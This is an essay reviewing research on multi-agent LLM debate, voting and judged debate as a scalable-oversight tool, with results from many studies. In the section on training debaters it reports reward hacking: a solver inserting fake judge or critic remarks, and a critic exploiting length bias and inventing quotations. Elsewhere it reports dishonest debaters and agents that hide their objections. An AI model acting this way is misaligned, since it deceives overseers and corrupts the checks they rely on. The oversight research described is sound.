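One way to reduce the number of model calls is to hold a debate only when it seems likely to help. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), Eo and colleagues start a debate only if the first agent's reported confidence is low. They found that this kept accuracy about the same with far fewer calls. The method depends on the first agent's reported confidence being lower when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

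Vamosi and Forkert, in *CRAwDAD*, instead used disagreement to decide whether to continue the debate. They used two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. One model answered, and the other checked the answer for flaws. If the second model agreed, the debate ended. If not, each model got at most one more turn.

The test had 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The hardest were about counterfactuals, such as whether a student who drank coffee before an exam would have scored lower without it.

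| Model | All questions, alone | All questions, after debate | Counterfactuals, alone | Counterfactuals, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.0% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 80.0% |

Qwen3 gained accuracy even though its partner was the weaker model. The two models agreed at once on 93% of the easiest questions and about three quarters of the counterfactual ones. The procedure needed only about 2.2 replies per question on average, so it used far less compute than most debates.

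Vamosi and Forkert compare these results with each model's first answer and do not report results for a vote. A suitable comparison, using a similar number of replies, would have been a vote of up to three answers from Qwen3, with the third drawn only if the first two differed. If Qwen3's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, this vote would be right about 93% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it is unclear which method would be more accurate.

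Disagreement was a better signal than confidence in this case. The models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and the debates corrected 577 answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Vamosi and Forkert calculate that relying on the first speaker's confidence alone would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%. But they had prompted the models to be confident, which probably made confidence less informative.

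The second model sees the first answer before giving its own, so it may repeat a mistake that it would not have made alone. Asking both models separately would avoid this and still need only two replies when they agree. Larger groups would also save many replies by skipping the debate when their first answers agree. In Wang and colleagues' study of wrong consensus, this would have removed 53% of the debates but left any unanimous opening errors uncorrected.

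### When debate did better

Debate has little room to improve on a vote when the questions are easy. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often Llama 3.1 70B solved them in 20 attempts. Averaged over all their methods, using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. They recommend a plain vote for up to three times the computation of one answer, and multi-agent methods only above that.

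Some stronger models also benefited more from debate. On one of Tran and Kiela's two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with debate than as a plain single agent at every budget. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. Part of that lead came from extra thinking, because Gemini often stopped well short of its budget when it worked alone. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to first consider several interpretations raised its score to 45.5%. On the other test, debate had no consistent advantage.

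Accuracy also depends on the form of the debate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested two kinds of debate with Pangu-7B, a small model from Huawei, but did not include a vote. Accuracy on school science questions rose from 86.9% to 90.3% when the agents could change their minds freely, but fell to 82.5% when two agents had to defend opposite sides before a judge. Debate with assigned sides also scored lower than a single answer by 13.3 points on hard arithmetic and 5.5 points on programming. Just switching on the model's reasoning mode gave 90.0% on the science questions.

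In most of these tests, every agent sees the same question and the same facts. Debate should help more when each agent knows something the others don't, because agents answering separately can't combine what they know, however many answers they give. *PACE* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw evidence that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further facts together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

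Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote of nearly equal cost scored 1.0%. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%, and a placebo debate with messages about other questions, which scored 24.8%. Debate beat the vote mainly because the vote nearly always chose the misleading candidate. A single agent with all the facts scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debating agents all mentioned every private fact they had in only 6% of the cases.

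The strongest model used for debate in these equal-cost tests was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may be better at passing relevant information to each other and at recognising sound objections, which would favour debate. They also make fewer mistakes alone, so a test would need much harder questions to show a difference between debate and voting.

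## Whether debate leads a judge to the truth

In a judged debate, two agents defend opposing answers to the end, and a judge then picks one. The main purpose is to help people, or weaker models, check the work of AI systems that know more than they do, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea and based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the chest problem, an agent defending a total of 560 has to claim that there are 245 emeralds. Its opponent only has to point out that twice 140 is 280. A judge who could not have solved the whole problem can still check that one multiplication. In a debate, unlike in a vote, one sound objection can defeat an answer no matter how many agents support it.

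Such a debate can be short because it follows only the disputed point. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, which is two too many. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After about 20 such splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

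Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though some may take an enormous amount of time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. Neither result shows how well real people or language models would judge.

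The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, because the language models of 2018 could not argue well enough. Two programs saw the image and took turns revealing single pixels to a weaker program, which acted as judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start, because that debater could then change its answer during the debate.

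### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In later experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which stood in for greater ability than the judge's. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations.

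Human judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 rather than 4.0. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of question. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and kept the one a second model rated most persuasive.

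| Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These gains would be smaller elsewhere, because here the judge cannot read the story. A judge who knows nothing about the story can only guess, so any genuine quotation is useful, and the debaters may help mainly by finding the right passages. When GPT-4-Turbo could read the story itself, it scored 92.5%, well above its score as the judge of a debate. Consultancy is also easy to beat, since its expert argues for the wrong answer half the time by design.

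### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine tests. In three of the tests, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate helped every judge on those three tests except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

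Five of the other tests covered subjects such as maths, logic and general knowledge, with no hidden article. Debate still beat consultancy on these, but it had almost no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after hearing a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse. Debate always raised accuracy in this study only when compared with consultancy, although Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported the increase without that limit.

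With newer models, debate has been useful under some conditions even when no text is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. The paper compared this with a setup in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

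The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
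| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether this explains the difference or whether, more simply, more capable models benefit more. The gain also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one halved it to 7.3 points for the first pair.

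Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain in programming, because two proposers, each defending its own solution, did not help the judge as much as one proposer and a critic. For these models, a single critique did nearly as well as a debate. In the three pairs that gained, removing every reply after the critic's first message left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject in general. Reading a debate raised accuracy on the specific claim from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

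The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds, because guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The debate group also started with a lower score than the consultancy group. With groups of about 90 and 80 people, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

Language models gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer these questions correctly, so a debate could do little to help them.

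### Persuasion against truth

The main objection to judged debate is that a skilled debater may win with the weaker case. If so, rewarding debaters for winning would make them more persuasive rather than more accurate.

Khan and colleagues looked for this effect in a tournament among 20 versions of four models. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the right answer, and the more accurate the judge became. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often. Persuasive skill apparently helps the honest side more when an opponent can quote the same story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, and they found no clear trend on tasks without a hidden article.

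Rhetoric also misled few judges in the debates between people. Michael and colleagues reviewed every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and blamed rhetoric or style in 8% of them, or about two debates. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. But in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, which is also a kind of persuasion.

Language models are easier to sway with style. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues had to limit their length. When it judged debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both, it was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free argument therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and much of the judge's accuracy came from the verified quotations rather than the arguing.

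Training models to win is a harder test of debate than choosing among their arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

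Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and less than a third of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, it did not develop such tricks, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

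The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew so long that it won nearly every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting the length of its responses. The critic began to invent quotations from the solver, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Such replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, perhaps because nobody had trained those critics to win and they rarely invented faults.

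A judge's existing beliefs can also decide the outcome. Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. To imitate such a judge, Carro and colleagues gave language models a false general belief in their instructions. Reading a debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These models may have been following their instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly a model would hold a mistaken belief of its own.

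Nearly all the evidence concerns questions with a definite answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this point to Quanta Magazine about the 2024 experiments, and it also applies to the later ones. On a moral or political question, there may be no quotation or calculation that shows which case is weaker, so style could influence the judge more.

### Fixed opposition compared with agreement

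Agents that seek agreement both argue for their own answers and judge each other's, and they can settle on a wrong answer when a correct agent gives way. In a judged debate, a judge who has defended neither answer considers both cases, so the outcome depends on that judge. Two strong debaters can fail to inform a judge who doesn't check their claims, and gpt-oss-20b mostly didn't check them when it was the judge.

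Carro and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches directly. In their study, several judges read a debate between fixed opponents, then either voted or discussed the case among themselves. For human judges, all the improvement came from the debate. Their individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. A majority vote scored 62.5%.

Seeking agreement did more harm among language models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed with true beliefs and others with false ones, a vote after the debate scored 53.8%, while panels that had to reach a consensus scored 44.0%. The score fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion even in panels where most members had been given the true belief. When the panels did not have to agree, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges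 in a wrong minority switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time.

Discussion worked better in panels of seven judges with different personas, drawn from five different models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minorities changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Discussion may therefore be worth trying when the members differ, and a plain vote is safer when they are copies of one model. Khan and colleagues also found that pooling people's separate verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%.

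Requiring a debater to attack the first answer is wasteful when that answer is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined debates in which one debater defended the answer it believed and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected the first debater's wrong answers much more often than when they heard that debater alone, but they also rejected slightly more of its right ones. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, so it didn't have to attack a solution it considered correct.

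The judge also usually has to choose between two answers, and in most of these experiments one of them was certain to be right. With real questions, both may be wrong. When ChatGPT and Bard worked on the interrupted download problem, both first answers were wrong, so a judge choosing between them could not have picked the right one. The models found it because they could change their answers.

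## Whether debate produces new insight

Supporters of debate hope for deeper reasoning as well as more right answers. "Deeper reasoning" is too vague to test as it stands, but a researcher could check whether a debate leads to any of these:

- a right answer that no agent gave at the start
- the discovery of an error that all the agents had made
- a solution with more valid steps than any of the opening ones
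- on a question with no single right answer, more relevant considerations than the agents raised separately

Accuracy measures none of them directly, because a group can become more accurate just by choosing better among the answers it already had. *When Debate Helps* separates these effects by sorting questions according to the opening answers. The gain over a vote is

gain = M × r + N × i − V × d

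M is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, N the share on which every agent is wrong, and V the share on which the vote is right. Debate ends with the right answer on a fraction r of the M questions and a fraction i of the N questions, and it loses the right answer on a fraction d of the V questions. Suppose two groups debate the same 100 questions:

| Opening answers | Questions | Right after debate A | Right after debate B |
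|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Vote wrong, at least one agent right | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Every agent wrong | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Debates A and B both beat the vote by five points, so a table of benchmark scores would show no difference between them. Debate A mostly recovered correct answers that an agent already had, while debate B solved half of the questions that every agent had initially got wrong.

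### Right answers that nobody gave at first

In Du and colleagues' interrupted download example, the debate ended with an answer that neither model had started with, but one example can't show how often this happens. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) measures this for optimisation modelling (turning a problem described in words into equations that a program can solve). A GPT-4o team and a DeepSeek-V3 team worked on 100 problems. Both were wrong on 34, and after debating they got 8 of those right. On the 30 problems that only one team had solved, debate ended with the right answer 26 times, while two methods that picked one of the teams' answers were right 23 and 16 times.

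Choosing between the two teams' answers can't solve a problem that both got wrong, so the 8 new answers are an advantage over selection. But the teams might have found those answers without the arguments. If each team, working alone, had a 12.5% chance of solving such a problem on a second attempt, at least one would succeed 23% of the time, about as often as the debate did.

*When Debate Helps* tested small models such as Qwen3-4B and found that debate's advantage over voting was larger where a minority of agents had the right answer in more of the cases that voting got wrong. The paper concludes that debate mostly uses right answers that agents gave at the start or soon after. Most of these debates would then be more like debate A than debate B.

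### Joining two halves

An exchange has a clearer advantage when each agent has part of the solution. Suppose two agents are asked for the largest number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The expression equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. Agent A notices that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and answers 2. Agent B notices that one of any three is a multiple of 3, and answers 3.

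A vote gives a tie, and routing can return only 2 or 3. If the agents read each other's reasons, either can work out that the product is a multiple of both 2 and 3, and therefore of 6. The product is exactly 6 when n = 2, so no larger number always divides it. The aggregator in a mixture of agents also reads both arguments, so it could combine them without a debate.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested whether groups of models can do this when the missing pieces are facts. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks modelled on a well-known experiment in social psychology. As in the *PACE* test with divided facts, the facts that all the agents share favour a wrong option, and each agent also has facts that the others lack. In one task, four agents choose between three shelters. One agent knows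 that the river's level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent needs both facts to rule out the bridge.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, all tasks | – | 30.1% | 80.7% |
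| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion helped in each of these cases but left a large gap. In further tests with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. Telling one agent in four to oppose the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The agents had more trouble sharing facts than combining them. When Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's score on a sample of 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. They also tried a less drastic remedy in which, for two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. With this method, GPT-4.1 scored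 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%.

Those improvements are probably overstated. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks, so a starting point of 17.3% on this sample is suspiciously low. Even so, both remedies came close to or exceeded what the best model achieved without them. These results suggest that asking agents for facts and objections is more useful than asking them to debate.

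People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found that groups spend much more time discussing facts that everyone knows than facts that only one member knows.

### Objections that agents keep to themselves

An agent that has spotted a shared error also has to mention it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model what happens when some agents don't. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority repeats the majority's answer anyway with probability c. Having done so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the small group of agents that are right changes in size each round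 by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The group grows only when c, the share of objections that agents hide, is below γ/(γ + a), which is about 0.55 when a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. With those values, the group grows by 27% a round if agents hide 30% of their objections and shrinks by 28% if they hide 80%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on tasks where the facts were split among the agents, using nine models that included GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Above a threshold specific to each group, the more agents withheld, the less discussion improved on the opening vote. Agents hid fewer objections when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

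Switching off a model's reasoning mode increased its gain from discussion. Models that reasoned first withheld objections less often, but when they went along with the majority, they were more likely to adopt its answer privately too. They also tended to share only the evidence that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion.

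However, these agents could hardly argue, because each message contained only a recommendation and at most one private clue. The experiment therefore tests whether agents pool evidence, not whether they can refute a bad argument. The pattern was also unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several linked facts. On these questions, agents that reconsidered moved away from the right answer more often than towards it.

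### When groups of people reason better

The best-known human precedent is the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

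Only about 10–20% of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task alone. When the psychologists Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70–80% solved it. Later studies found smaller but large effects. Maciejovsky and Budescu recorded 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), and Mercier and colleagues found 20% and 63% in 2016. *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective than individual* (2011), a study of 123 psychology students, also found that pairs did better than individuals.

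Discussion works well here because anyone who sees the answer can demonstrate it. A member who picks the 7 can ask what would follow if there were a vowel on the back, and the others can check the reasoning without trusting the speaker. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". A question of taste or policy may have no answer that can be demonstrated this way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people share a goal but disagree, and argue in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way.

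Truth can win in a group without any new insight, because one member who is already right can convince the rest. If each person has a 10–20% chance of being right, a group of five has a 41–67% chance of including someone who is, so this could explain much of the improvement. Groups in the 1998 experiment were right 70–80% of the time, which is above that range, so some may have found the answer together.

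People may not need to argue to learn from one another. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions and found that people learned as much from those as from ordinary group work. They attribute this to the pooling of information and the feedback people got from their payoffs. Debating models usually get no such feedback.

Groups of small language models are much less reliable than groups of people at adopting a right answer that one member has found. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one copy of Ministral-3-8B found the right answer to 53.0% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a maths test, but the group's final answer was right for only 20.7% of all the problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between these two figures was 9.3 points. These groups failed even though an agent can demonstrate the answer to a maths problem, which is a condition that suits groups of people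 well.

### Training one model on debates

If debates contain better reasoning than separate answers do, a model should be able to learn from the transcripts. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debate, Train, Evolve* with six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three agents debated each problem until they agreed or ran out of rounds. The researchers then trained a single model on the results without an answer key. The reward was up to 2 points for matching the group's final answer, half a point for using the right format and up to half a point for being brief.

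These are the results on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school maths test:

| Model | Before training | Debate of three | After training, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

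The trained models gained an average of 8.9 points and beat the debates by 2.4 points, while giving only one answer per question. Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on ordinary grade-school maths, the models gained an average of 2.5 points on a school science test.

This doesn't establish that the models learned anything from the arguments. The reward depends on the group's final answer, which a plain vote could also supply, and Srivastava and colleagues compare the trained models only with the untrained ones and with debate. They don't test models trained on voted answers, though one of their results suggests that such models might score about as well. Training on all the problems gave scores 4.4 points higher than training only on those the agents had debated, so the problems on which they agreed at once were useful too. The full set was also larger,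 which could explain the difference by itself.

A second round of debate and training added at most 0.8 points and often lowered the scores. If each round of debate kept producing better reasoning for the model to learn, the gains would probably have continued for longer, although small models also tend to forget earlier skills with repeated training.

### Debate inside a single model

Some of the benefit of debate may already be available in one model. Reasoning models write at length before answering, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, 2026) argue that this text often works like a conversation between people who disagree. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with related models that don't reason at length, on 8,262 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label questions that were then answered, changes of perspective, conflicts between views, and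 attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for text length, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective.

To test whether this style improves reasoning, the researchers changed the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

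The effect is large, but it may have little to do with conversation in general. Strengthening randomly chosen other conversational features gave only about four points more than strengthening unrelated ones. A model that writes "Oh!" may simply be more likely to check its work, and the number of checks did rise sharply. But Kim, Lai and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the effect to checking and similar habits, an estimate that depends on a statistical model and on another language model's count of those habits.

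The study also trained small models in two stages, first on Countdown problems written as dialogues or monologues, and then with rewards for right answers. After 40 steps of the second stage, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. Llama-3.2-3B scored 40% and 18% after 150 steps. A dialogue can include a failed attempt and its correction, which is useful practice for a puzzle that people solve by trial and error. A version of Qwen2.5-3B that skipped the first stage eventually caught up, and its output began to include self-questioning along the way, although this was not rewarded.

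These experiments support the idea that raising and answering objections helps a model reason. They give less support to using several agents, since one model can do this alone. They also fit Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent does about as well as a debate when it is allowed to reason at enough length. But the voices in one model's reasoning share its training and its gaps in knowledge, so another model could still catch an error they all miss.

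### Questions with no right answer

Insight may matter most in writing, research and policy, where there is the least evidence about debate. Neither Choi and colleagues' summarisation test nor Qian's debates on opinion questions measured whether debate produced better reasons.

Kim, Lai and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It rejected "deep-seated" because the original didn't contain that idea, and chose "hurled" over "cast" because "cast" was too weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified seven perspectives in this reasoning and only one in DeepSeek-V3's. This shows that R1 weighed alternatives, but not that its final sentence was better.

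Language models' ratings of depth are poor evidence of new insight because debate tends to produce features that these models rate highly. A debate yields more text than a single answer, and a model judge may favour length over quality, as GPT-4-Turbo did in Khan and colleagues' debates. Srivastava and colleagues observed the same bias in debating agents, which favoured the longer of two conflicting solutions even when its logic was weak. A debate also presents two sides, which can make the text seem thoughtful even if one side has no good case. Both objections can be raised against SocraSynth's ratings, which were higher for debate than for question and answer.

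### A convincing test

A good test of insight would start with questions that the agents almost never solve alone. To find them, researchers could sample each model 50 times and keep the questions with no right answers, or almost none, since a model that fails once might succeed on its next attempt. If the agents then solved a fair number of these questions by debating, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

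Agents working alone should also get as many chances to reconsider as agents in a debate, as in *Who Convinced Whom?*, and as many tokens. That study also left out questions on which a program couldn't read some of the answers, because most of these failures came in the first round and would have made the vote look worse than it was. A placebo debate, like the one in *PACE*, would show whether the content of the messages matters.

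Another useful method is to hold the opening answers fixed and change only the evidence offered for them. *When Debate Helps* did this and found that correct evidence made a model more likely to choose the right answer. Repeating the test with well-written but false evidence would show whether models respond to the truth of an argument or only to its presence. In mathematics, a proof-checking program could confirm that each new step is valid.

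For open questions, an editor could cut the final texts to the same length, and experts could then read them without knowing which method had produced each one. The experts would list the considerations in each text and mark which were true, relevant and missing from the agents' separate answers. The comparison should include one model that reads all the separate answers and combines them, because pooling alone might produce a longer list of considerations.
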